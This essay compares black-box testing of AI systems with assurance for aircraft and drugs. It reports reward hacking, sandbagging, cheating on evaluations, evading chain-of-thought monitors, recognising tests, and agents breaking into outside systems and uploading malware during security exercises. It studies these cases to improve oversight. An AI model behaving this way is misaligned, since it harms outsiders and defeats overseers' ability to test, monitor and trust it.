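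The process also made N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in people. One step of the synthesis used azide, a toxic nitrogen compound, and the company used nitrite to destroy the leftover azide. The solvent could contain or release small amounts of dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite in acid to form NDMA. Chemists had known about this kind of reaction for more than a century, but the company had not adequately considered whether it could occur in the new process. The FDA admitted in 2019 that regulators had not fully understood the risk either.

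Routine purity tests could easily miss the NDMA. The FDA limited NDMA to 96 nanograms a day, which is 0.3 parts per million of the highest daily dose of valsartan, 320 mg. The usual threshold for identifying an impurity is 0.10%, or 320 micrograms in that dose, more than 3,000 times the NDMA limit.

In 2018 a customer found an unexplained peak while testing the ingredient for leftover solvents, and chemists identified it as NDMA. The FDA also criticised the company for not properly investigating other unexplained peaks. An unexplained peak, like a line of aircraft code that no requirement accounts for, may be harmless but has to be investigated.

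Unlike the patients harmed by heparin, these patients did not suddenly fall ill. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected drug every day for four years, one extra case of cancer might occur among them over their lifetimes. Neither their doctors nor a clinical trial could have detected that case among the thousands that would probably occur anyway. Companies recalled the drug because chemists had identified a substance in it that toxicologists knew could be harmful.

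Regulators in Europe and the United States then told manufacturers to work out whether their own processes could form NDMA or other nitrosamines, and to test any product at risk. They soon found NDMA in the heartburn drug ranitidine, where it could build up during storage. The FDA asked companies to withdraw ranitidine in 2020.

The valsartan case shows a limit of both design knowledge and testing. Chemists who follow the ICH guideline on DNA-damaging impurities will not assess NDMA unless someone thinks to list it as a possible impurity.

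### TGN1412: a first dose based on healthy monkeys

On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in a London hospital gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. The German company TeGenero hoped to use the antibody to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within about 90 minutes, the six men given the antibody became ill. Their immune systems released a flood of signalling molecules, several of their organs began to fail, and they needed intensive care. All six survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

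Britain's drug regulator found no contamination or mistake in the dose. It concluded that the antibody had acted in a way the earlier tests had not predicted.

The company had been cautious by the standards of the time. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg without serious harm. The usual calculation, which includes a conversion factor of 3.1 for monkeys, would have permitted a first dose of about 1.6 mg/kg. The volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg, a sixteenth of that.

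An expert group set up by the British government looked instead at what the antibody would do in the body. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells, and can activate them without the second signal they normally need. About half the receptors are occupied when plasma contains 0.28 mg of the antibody per litre. A 70 kg man who received 0.1 mg/kg had 7 mg in about three litres of plasma, or 2.3 mg per litre, so about 90% of his receptors were occupied (2.3/(2.3 + 0.28)). To occupy only a tenth of them, the doctors would have had to give him less than 0.1 mg in total.

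The company had chosen monkeys partly because the antibody attached to the monkey receptor much as it did to the human one. Scientists later found that one kind of memory T cell lacks the receptor in those monkeys but has it in people, where those cells probably caused the reaction. Laboratory tests on human cells had also missed the danger, because the antibody did little when it floated freely in a dish. The cells reacted strongly when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface.

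In 2007, European regulators advised companies to consider the minimum anticipated biological effect level when choosing a first dose, especially for drugs with new or poorly understood actions. A Russian company later tested the same antibody in volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and did not see the same reaction.

The doctors could also have limited the harm without understanding the drug any better. They started each man's infusion about ten minutes after the previous one. If they had waited a few hours, they would probably have seen the first man fall ill and spared the other five. The expert group recommended such a gap, which is now normal practice for risky new drugs.

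### CAST: the drugs worked as intended and more patients died

In the first four cases, people knew too little about the product or failed to share what they knew. In the fifth, doctors had good reason to think they understood the treatment, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the American government funded, showed that they were wrong.

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and the FDA had approved both to treat irregular heart rhythms. Many doctors therefore gave such drugs to patients who had few or no symptoms, hoping to prevent a fatal rhythm.

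The researchers first gave each patient the drugs, and generally admitted patients to the main trial only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an effective drug or take a placebo. They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

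The death rate was therefore 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected between one and two deaths over ten months with treatment, and about one without. Few doctors would have noticed that difference, particularly since their patients' heart tracings were improving.

The likely explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is scarred or short of oxygen, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Researchers had known that such drugs could sometimes do this, but not that the risk would outweigh the expected benefit in these patients. Doctors understood how the drugs suppressed extra beats but wrongly inferred that patients with fewer extra beats would live longer.

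After the results came out, the FDA restricted the drugs to patients with more dangerous rhythms. CAST also made researchers and regulators much warier of surrogate endpoints. London gives a similar example from breast cancer. Doctors expected larger doses of chemotherapy to kill more of the tumour, so they gave many women very high doses followed by a transplant, until trials found that this was more toxic than standard treatment and no more effective.

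CAST is strong evidence for London's view that a persuasive explanation cannot replace a trial. But the drugs had already passed one kind of test, because earlier studies had shown that they suppressed extra heartbeats. The CAST researchers found the harm because they counted deaths, and about 1,500 patients were enough to detect it because it was common.

### What case reports can show

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often missing knowledge leads to harm. If one aircraft function that depended on a single sensor caused a crash, the accident report could look the same whether there were ten such functions or a thousand. The ratio of four cases of too little knowledge to one of too much confidence also means little, since adding torcetrapib or radical mastectomy would change it.

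Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 2015 email about a single sensor stands out because two aircraft later crashed. At the time it was one of many questions Boeing's engineers asked each other, and most of the reassuring answers may have been correct. Closer FAA involvement would plausibly have improved MCAS, but nobody can rerun the certification to check.

Case reports are better at showing how a product passed its tests and still caused harm. One more test would have exposed each of the first four problems, but people had to know something about the inside of the product to choose the right test. They would not have tested valsartan for NDMA unless they suspected that the manufacturing process could form it, and they had little reason to test TGN1412 fixed to a surface until they asked how it came into contact with immune cells in the body. Heparin is a partial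 exception, because a general examination of its structure could have revealed a contaminant that nobody suspected.

To find out how often design knowledge prevents harm, researchers would have to choose products before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could then compare products whose designs people understood well with those that had only passed tests.

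## Experiments and observations on AI systems judged by their behaviour

AI researchers can run a similar experiment by planting a flaw in a model, giving the model to people who don't know what the flaw is, and seeing which methods uncover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran a well-known early test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out its objective. This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but one model and four teams are too few to establish which methods were responsible.

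### Planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search more than 11,000 times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 unwanted habits, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit it. In each run, the agent questioned one model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its habit. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

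The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the target's internals, by having a second AI model write many varied scraps of text for the target to continue. Other tools read or altered the target's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points for models with tougher training against confessing.

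These results suggest that looking inside a model doesn't always work better than questioning it. But the best outside tool worked mainly on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models that had learned from examples of the habit and had the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future commercial models will resemble. They also warn that such narrow training may leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find than one that develops by accident.

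Outside methods may also work partly because many models write down what they are doing in a *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that precedes the answer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases, in which outside auditing succeeded more often on models that more often stated the bias in their chain of thought (correlation 0.79).

Unlike Marks's experiment, the one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models with no hidden problem. Auditors were given five models, two of which a rival team had trained to underperform on certain tests. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model in the belief that it was harmless.

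The auditors had 160 person-hours and could use both outside and inside methods. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three innocent ones, partly because the rival team had given the models odd but harmless habits. The result suggests that a regulator couldn't have relied on these methods. It doesn't show that they are worse than guessing, because someone who flipped a coin for each model would do at least this badly about 19% of the time.

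In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, which may be good enough for a tester who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging might be harder to remove if it arose from a model's own goals, and that a single team examining so few models can't provide reliable error rates.

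### A flaw nobody planted

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

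In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. Its investigators then tested that explanation by showing fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence about 1% of the time.

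The investigators also added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. In 88% of these runs it wrote that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It gave up that route only when a line of text stated explicitly that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

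This was black-box testing, and it corrected a mistake that came from reading the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried one of its automated monitors on the incident, the monitor made the same mistake, wrongly concluding from the chain of thought that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

But the investigators designed these tests after the event. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Boeing's testing of MCAS had a similar gap.

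Four incidents can't establish how common such flaws are. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. This suggests they are rare, although many of those runs may have given the model no opportunity to do similar harm.

### Telling a test from real use

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

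*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model received 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, with up to five questions about whether each was a test. Each transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. In a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the test would score higher between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

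Some of this ability may be sensitivity to writing style. Every model rated conversations written by one Claude model as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. Li and colleagues devised a partial correction, but the 76% to 89% range doesn't include it.

They also measured only what models can do when asked. A model that can recognise a test might not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, or might consider it without behaving differently. Records of what models write unprompted help address the first possibility. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

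Models are probably aware of being tested more often than their text shows. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from a method that looks for signs of test awareness in the model's activations. In 6.5% of the conversational turns examined, the activations suggested awareness but the text didn't mention it. The text did mention it in another 1.1%. If the method is accurate, someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these cases. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, also describes awareness of evaluation as significant and "not always verbalized".

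Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by suppressing the activations linked to that awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of trying this on that model. The model misbehaved modestly more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests, and results on other tests changed little. It may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic points out that a model might recognise misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, and would do that in real use too. In that case, the suppression removed a safeguard, and the original test results were accurate.

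Even a modest effect could matter for rare failures. If a model recognised 90% of its tests and behaved unusually well in those, 3,000 clean runs would count as only 300, and the 3/T bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

### One model, three scores

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working hours, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

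In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

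| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A made-up example shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the four attempts that involved cheating. The same behaviour therefore gives the model a horizon below, above or exactly at 20 hours, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

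METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants software that meets its specification. It could mislead someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and finding the exploit may take skill. Either way, a tester has to know what each task's designers intended and inspect what the model did, since a cheat can produce a passing result. Prompts and the wording of instructions probably also affect how often a model cheats.

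METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress.

METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, as the model might have learned to avoid detection. It says no traditional test before release can settle whether this has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

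### Fixes accepted on their test results

The studies so far used tests to find flaws, but in August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner used tests to judge repairs designed by AI agents (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

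Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method achieved 75% of the possible improvement, or 30 of 40 percentage points. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one. They also tested the methods on larger models, on a benchmark the agents never saw, and in simulated conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

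The best methods improved scores on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems and did better in nearly all the simulated conversations. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

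Anthropic's announcement also says that the fixes worked without degrading the models' capabilities, which is more than the tests support. The check rejected a method only if the trained model's range of plausible scores fell entirely below the original's. With 200 questions and a score of around 70%, each range extends about six points either way, so a model could lose 12 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the training had done no harm and the results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be roughly one in 1,000, the same as ten tails in a row. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

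The study was only partly black-box. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. People can therefore learn from the paper and code what data and procedure produced a given fix, but not what changed inside the model. A drug's manufacturing file similarly records how the factory made the drug.

A second monitor looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had only rerun a model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed.

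Better scores on these tests are a surrogate endpoint, like the suppression of irregular heartbeats in CAST. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training or real use. The agents also can't work on a problem that nobody has written a test for. They would have had no benchmark for the situation in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, because Anthropic hadn't anticipated that situation.

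In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% in audits that used simulated conversations, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score in those same audits, so the 65% isn't an independent check.

### What people can read of a model's reasoning

Auditors rely heavily on the chain of thought. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to follow-up questions more than the other methods it used to investigate its incidents, because researchers have the most experience with those two.

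OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the chain of thought is becoming a worse source of evidence. It says the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked the model to hide.

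OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but hard to interpret if the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%, Sol would get 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved half as often and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40%. The results of OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but those are also tests of behaviour.

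Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning steps at all. They are less worried about its effect on Astra itself.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Interpretability tools are the obvious candidates and can already provide useful clues. Anthropic used one tool that translates a model's activations into paragraphs of English and another that scores how strongly the activations resemble the pattern for a given word. The first can produce false statements and the second gives only single words, so Anthropic treats a finding as meaningful evidence when the two agree. For Mythos 5, the tools "weakly suggested" that the model was sometimes less confident than its statements implied.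 This falls far short of an aircraft engineer's ability to trace a line of code to the requirement it serves.

An auditor also has to know how to follow up a clue. One of the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' study cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool gave the auditing agent a good clue when it detected activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't discover the cheating.

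## Which parts of the comparison apply to AI-built systems

Some parts of the comparison with aircraft and medicines apply to *AI-built systems*, meaning software or AI models that other AI systems largely designed, wrote or trained. Other parts rest on a misreading of what regulators do. A hospital that wants an AI model to read mammograms could cite aircraft and medicines as reasons to rely on tests, and so could a company that lets AI agents rewrite its software. The hospital has the stronger case, because its model has one job and doctors can usually find out later who had cancer.

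### Unexplained benefits and tolerable failures

The comparison with drugs holds for unexplained benefits. As London argued, doctors use drugs that nobody can explain, so a regulator who rejected a diagnostic model only because nobody could explain its accuracy would be stricter than the FDA. This applies whether people or AI agents trained the model, because a randomised trial measures patients' health either way. But the precedent covers only the benefit, since the maker of an unexplained drug still has to supply its chemistry and toxicology.

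The comparison holds in part for failure rates. Aircraft and drugs sometimes kill people, and nobody can reasonably demand that AI systems never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest that weak assurance might mean a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. They associate the first two with DO-178C's levels D and C, and they think an AI system that could threaten humanity's survival might need a rate of one in a trillion. Testers could support the weakest of these claims with 3,000 failure-free trials, but the strictest would take three trillion.

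Aircraft engineers choose an acceptable failure rate by working out what each failure would do. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't, because the same arithmetic error might spoil a recipe or cause an overdose. Heavy use also makes rare failures frequent, since a model that fails once in a million requests will fail a thousand times a day if it answers a billion requests daily. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the main AI laws and frameworks in Europe, the United States and China don't specify an acceptable failure rate.

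### Exact copies and new versions

A developer can make exact copies of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Drug companies work hard to keep their batches alike, so AI has an advantage here.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the developer can change the model's instructions, tools or settings without changing its weights. Seemingly trivial differences can affect the model's behavior. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

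A retrained model is also a new product, like an antibody that is now made in a bigger tank. The antibody's maker has to show that any differences between the old and new versions don't matter. An AI developer can compare the old and new models' test scores but mostly can't tell which changes in the weights matter.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a similar rule in DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools that engineers use in certification. If engineers move an approved tool to a new environment, they have to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself changes, they have to work out which of the old evidence still counts and redo the rest. An AI developer who followed this rule would usually have to rerun all the tests on each new version, which is cheap for a benchmark but very expensive for a clinical trial.

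### Requirements to trace to

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it meets the requirements, and assemble the whole argument for its safety. Bloomfield and Rushby trace aircraft accidents, such as those involving MCAS, to the work on requirements rather than to verification.

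Machine learning makes it hard to specify and verify how a system works, because nobody wrote down the method that the model learned. The first five steps are also hard for a general-purpose model, since its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Aviation has no precedent for giving such a model a safety certificate on its own, because the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. The comparison works better for a model with one defined job, because engineers can at least write requirements for it and test against them.

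Zietsman proposes keeping some traceability by applying it to the documents people write to govern an AI system, such as a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. He accepts that nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements, but reviewers can check whether the instructions define success, state when they need review, and explain how someone will verify the results. He had AI models score 34 such documents, and none of the documents gave a condition under which it would expire.

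A model may not follow even perfect instructions. Zietsman agrees, and claims only that people can use a good document to know when to look again. He also admits that he designed the scoring scheme, so the low scores don't show that the scheme measures anything important.

Anthropic's security incidents show both the value and the limits of his idea. If the models' instructions had listed the lack of internet access as an assumption for someone to check, Anthropic might have found the open connection. But better documentation would not have stopped Mythos 5 from continuing its attack after writing that the target might be real.

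### Hazards in the parts

Drug regulators want to know a drug's composition because its ingredients can reveal dangers that tests miss. Developers can print every weight in an AI model, so they arguably know its composition better than a chemist knows a tablet's, but the weights don't reveal dangers in the same way. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing AI, describes the case that led to America's 1938 drug law. A company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped it around the country. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A toxicologist with the list of ingredients could have raised the alarm.

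A programmer can read AI-written code and recognise a dangerous line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The auditing experiments described earlier suggest that tools for looking inside models can provide clues, but not reliable warnings. On this point, the comparison applies to much of the software that AI agents write and hardly at all to the models they train.

### Tests that resemble use

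Patients in a drug trial have the same organs as the people who take the drug later, although they are often healthier. A language model's users, by contrast, keep finding tasks for it that no tester imagined.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. It reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the length and variety of real tasks.

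Short tests can miss harmful behavior that is likely in longer tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests and about 86% of 2,000-step tasks.

Drug trials also depend on the drug behaving the same whether or not it is being tested. The comparison fails here because many AI models can often tell a test from real use, and testers can't reliably prevent this. Heparin is a partial exception, because someone probably chose the adulterant to pass the standard test, but the drug itself did not adapt. Ordinary software written by AI agents won't usually recognise a test, but the agents may tailor it to any tests they can see, as StrongDM found.

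### Staged release and recall

OpenAI's pause is a good example of staged exposure. A small group used the model, staff noticed the failures, and the company added safeguards before restoring limited access. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also replace it for every user at once, which is faster than repairing a fleet of aircraft. But it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

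Starting with few users limits the damage only if the damage depends on the number of users. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Bloomfield and Rushby's case for increasing aircraft use year by year also starts from justified confidence in the design, and they don't think anyone can have that confidence in a machine-learning model.

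### Guarding a component that nobody understands

To deal with this lack of understanding, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* to treat the AI as untrusted and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it. They call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". Engineers have long handled purchased software of uncertain origin in a similar way.

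A guard can work without a detailed model of the system it guards. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can monitor just a few temperatures, pressures and flows. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours, and engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that its guard contains any fault. If these estimates are right, the combined rate of dangerous moves that the guard fails to stop is at most about one in 10 million hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷), even though nobody has explained how the controller works.

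The main difficulty is that a guard may need AI too. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, and conventional software does this badly. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that engineers can layer several different guards, with conventional systems at the bottom. This helps, but two vision models trained on similar images might miss the same pedestrian, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry. For a general-purpose assistant, even defining a correct answer can be hard. A simple guard can cut off an agent's internet access but can't check whether its legal advice is sound.

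Aviation research partly supports their caution. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that machine learning has been shown to be compatible with existing development processes only up to level C, and only in selected uses such as recognising runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient at levels B and A. Europe's aviation regulator published draft guidance in June 2026 that extends its earlier proposals from machine learning to AI in general.

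Christensen and colleagues also describe a way around the problem for systems that warn pilots of collisions. Engineers can calculate the right advice for each situation in advance, but the table of answers is too big for an aircraft's computer. A neural network can store most of the same information in much less space, with some errors. The researchers tested their networks on every situation in a simplified table and saved the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the computer would check this short list of corrections before using the network.

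For vertical manoeuvres, the table had about 36 million entries. The networks got about 98% of them right. The combined system was roughly a twentieth of the size of the reference table and agreed with it everywhere, even though nobody knew how the networks worked.

Black-box testing was enough for this purpose because the researchers had a correct answer for every input they wanted to check. They still had to trust the table, and their check doesn't cover situations between its entries. The full versions of these systems would also need far larger tables. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words.

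### Certifying a failure rate from outside

Levy and Perl want regulators to set a maximum failure rate and a range of conditions for each AI system, so that testers can check compliance without seeing inside it. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The regulator might set a limit of one failure in a billion hours and name glare, scratches on the lens and electrical noise as the conditions.

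Testers would start with images that the network classifies correctly and add many small random disturbances to each. They would record how strongly the network favours its best wrong answer, then fit a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the network would choose it. This lets them estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in their tests. In small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the true rate, the estimates were within 1%.

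An error that small is fine if a system fails 5% of the time. If the target is one in a billion, an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times too large. The method also uses a general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to allow for having tested only a sample of images. To get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, testers would need

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

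At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. A margin of one in 1,000 would require only 2.3 million images.

The method also starts from correctly classified images and measures how easily a disturbance makes a right answer wrong, so it wouldn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear photograph. Levy and Perl themselves warn that random samples could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate no longer holds if real conditions differ from the tested ones. Language models' scores also often don't fit a bell curve.

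The best defense of certifying an AI system by tests is that current rules often accept documents that make no testable claim. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test and prove the certificate wrong if it is, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the system's weights. This seems a real improvement for a narrow system whose failures do limited harm, but it can't replace knowledge of the design where failures must be extremely rare.

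### Borrowing the licensing process

Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and agree with the developer on an experiment to check each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify the conditions for its use and the safety measures the developer had to continue. Most of this scheme comes from the FAA's procedure for new aircraft.

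The FAA can write useful requirements because engineers know a lot about how aircraft fail. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a comprehensive list of requirements for advanced AI, or reliable experiments to check them. A regulator that copied the FAA's process without this knowledge might officially approve weak tests. A threshold based on computing power could also miss some dangerous models and catch some safe ones.

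Supporters could reply that an AI regulator might develop expertise after gaining the power to refuse approval, as the FDA did with much of its own. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug and no power to check whether drugs worked, and Congress strengthened the law in 1962. But chemists in 1937 already knew how to detect the poison, and the company hadn't tested for it. AI researchers don't have an equally dependable test for a dangerous model. Licensing could still be worthwhile if the regulator were willing to refuse approval over poor evidence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

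### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He published his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, in July (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he isn't a neutral witness.

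The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. The agents took 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, and read the resulting guide himself. He monitored the agents, and when something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The change added more than a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about one line a second, day and night, to read them all in 11 days. He relied instead on a test suite with a million checks, the original source code, and reviews of each change by other copies of the model.

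DO-178C gives a way to judge this evidence, even though Bun doesn't control aircraft. The table shows roughly what each part of the evidence would contribute if a manufacturer wanted to use the new version of Bun at level D or level A.

| Evidence | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Much of the testing, once engineers had linked the tests to reviewed requirements and run them on the aircraft's type of computer | A starting point. Engineers would also have to test the low-level requirements and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome |
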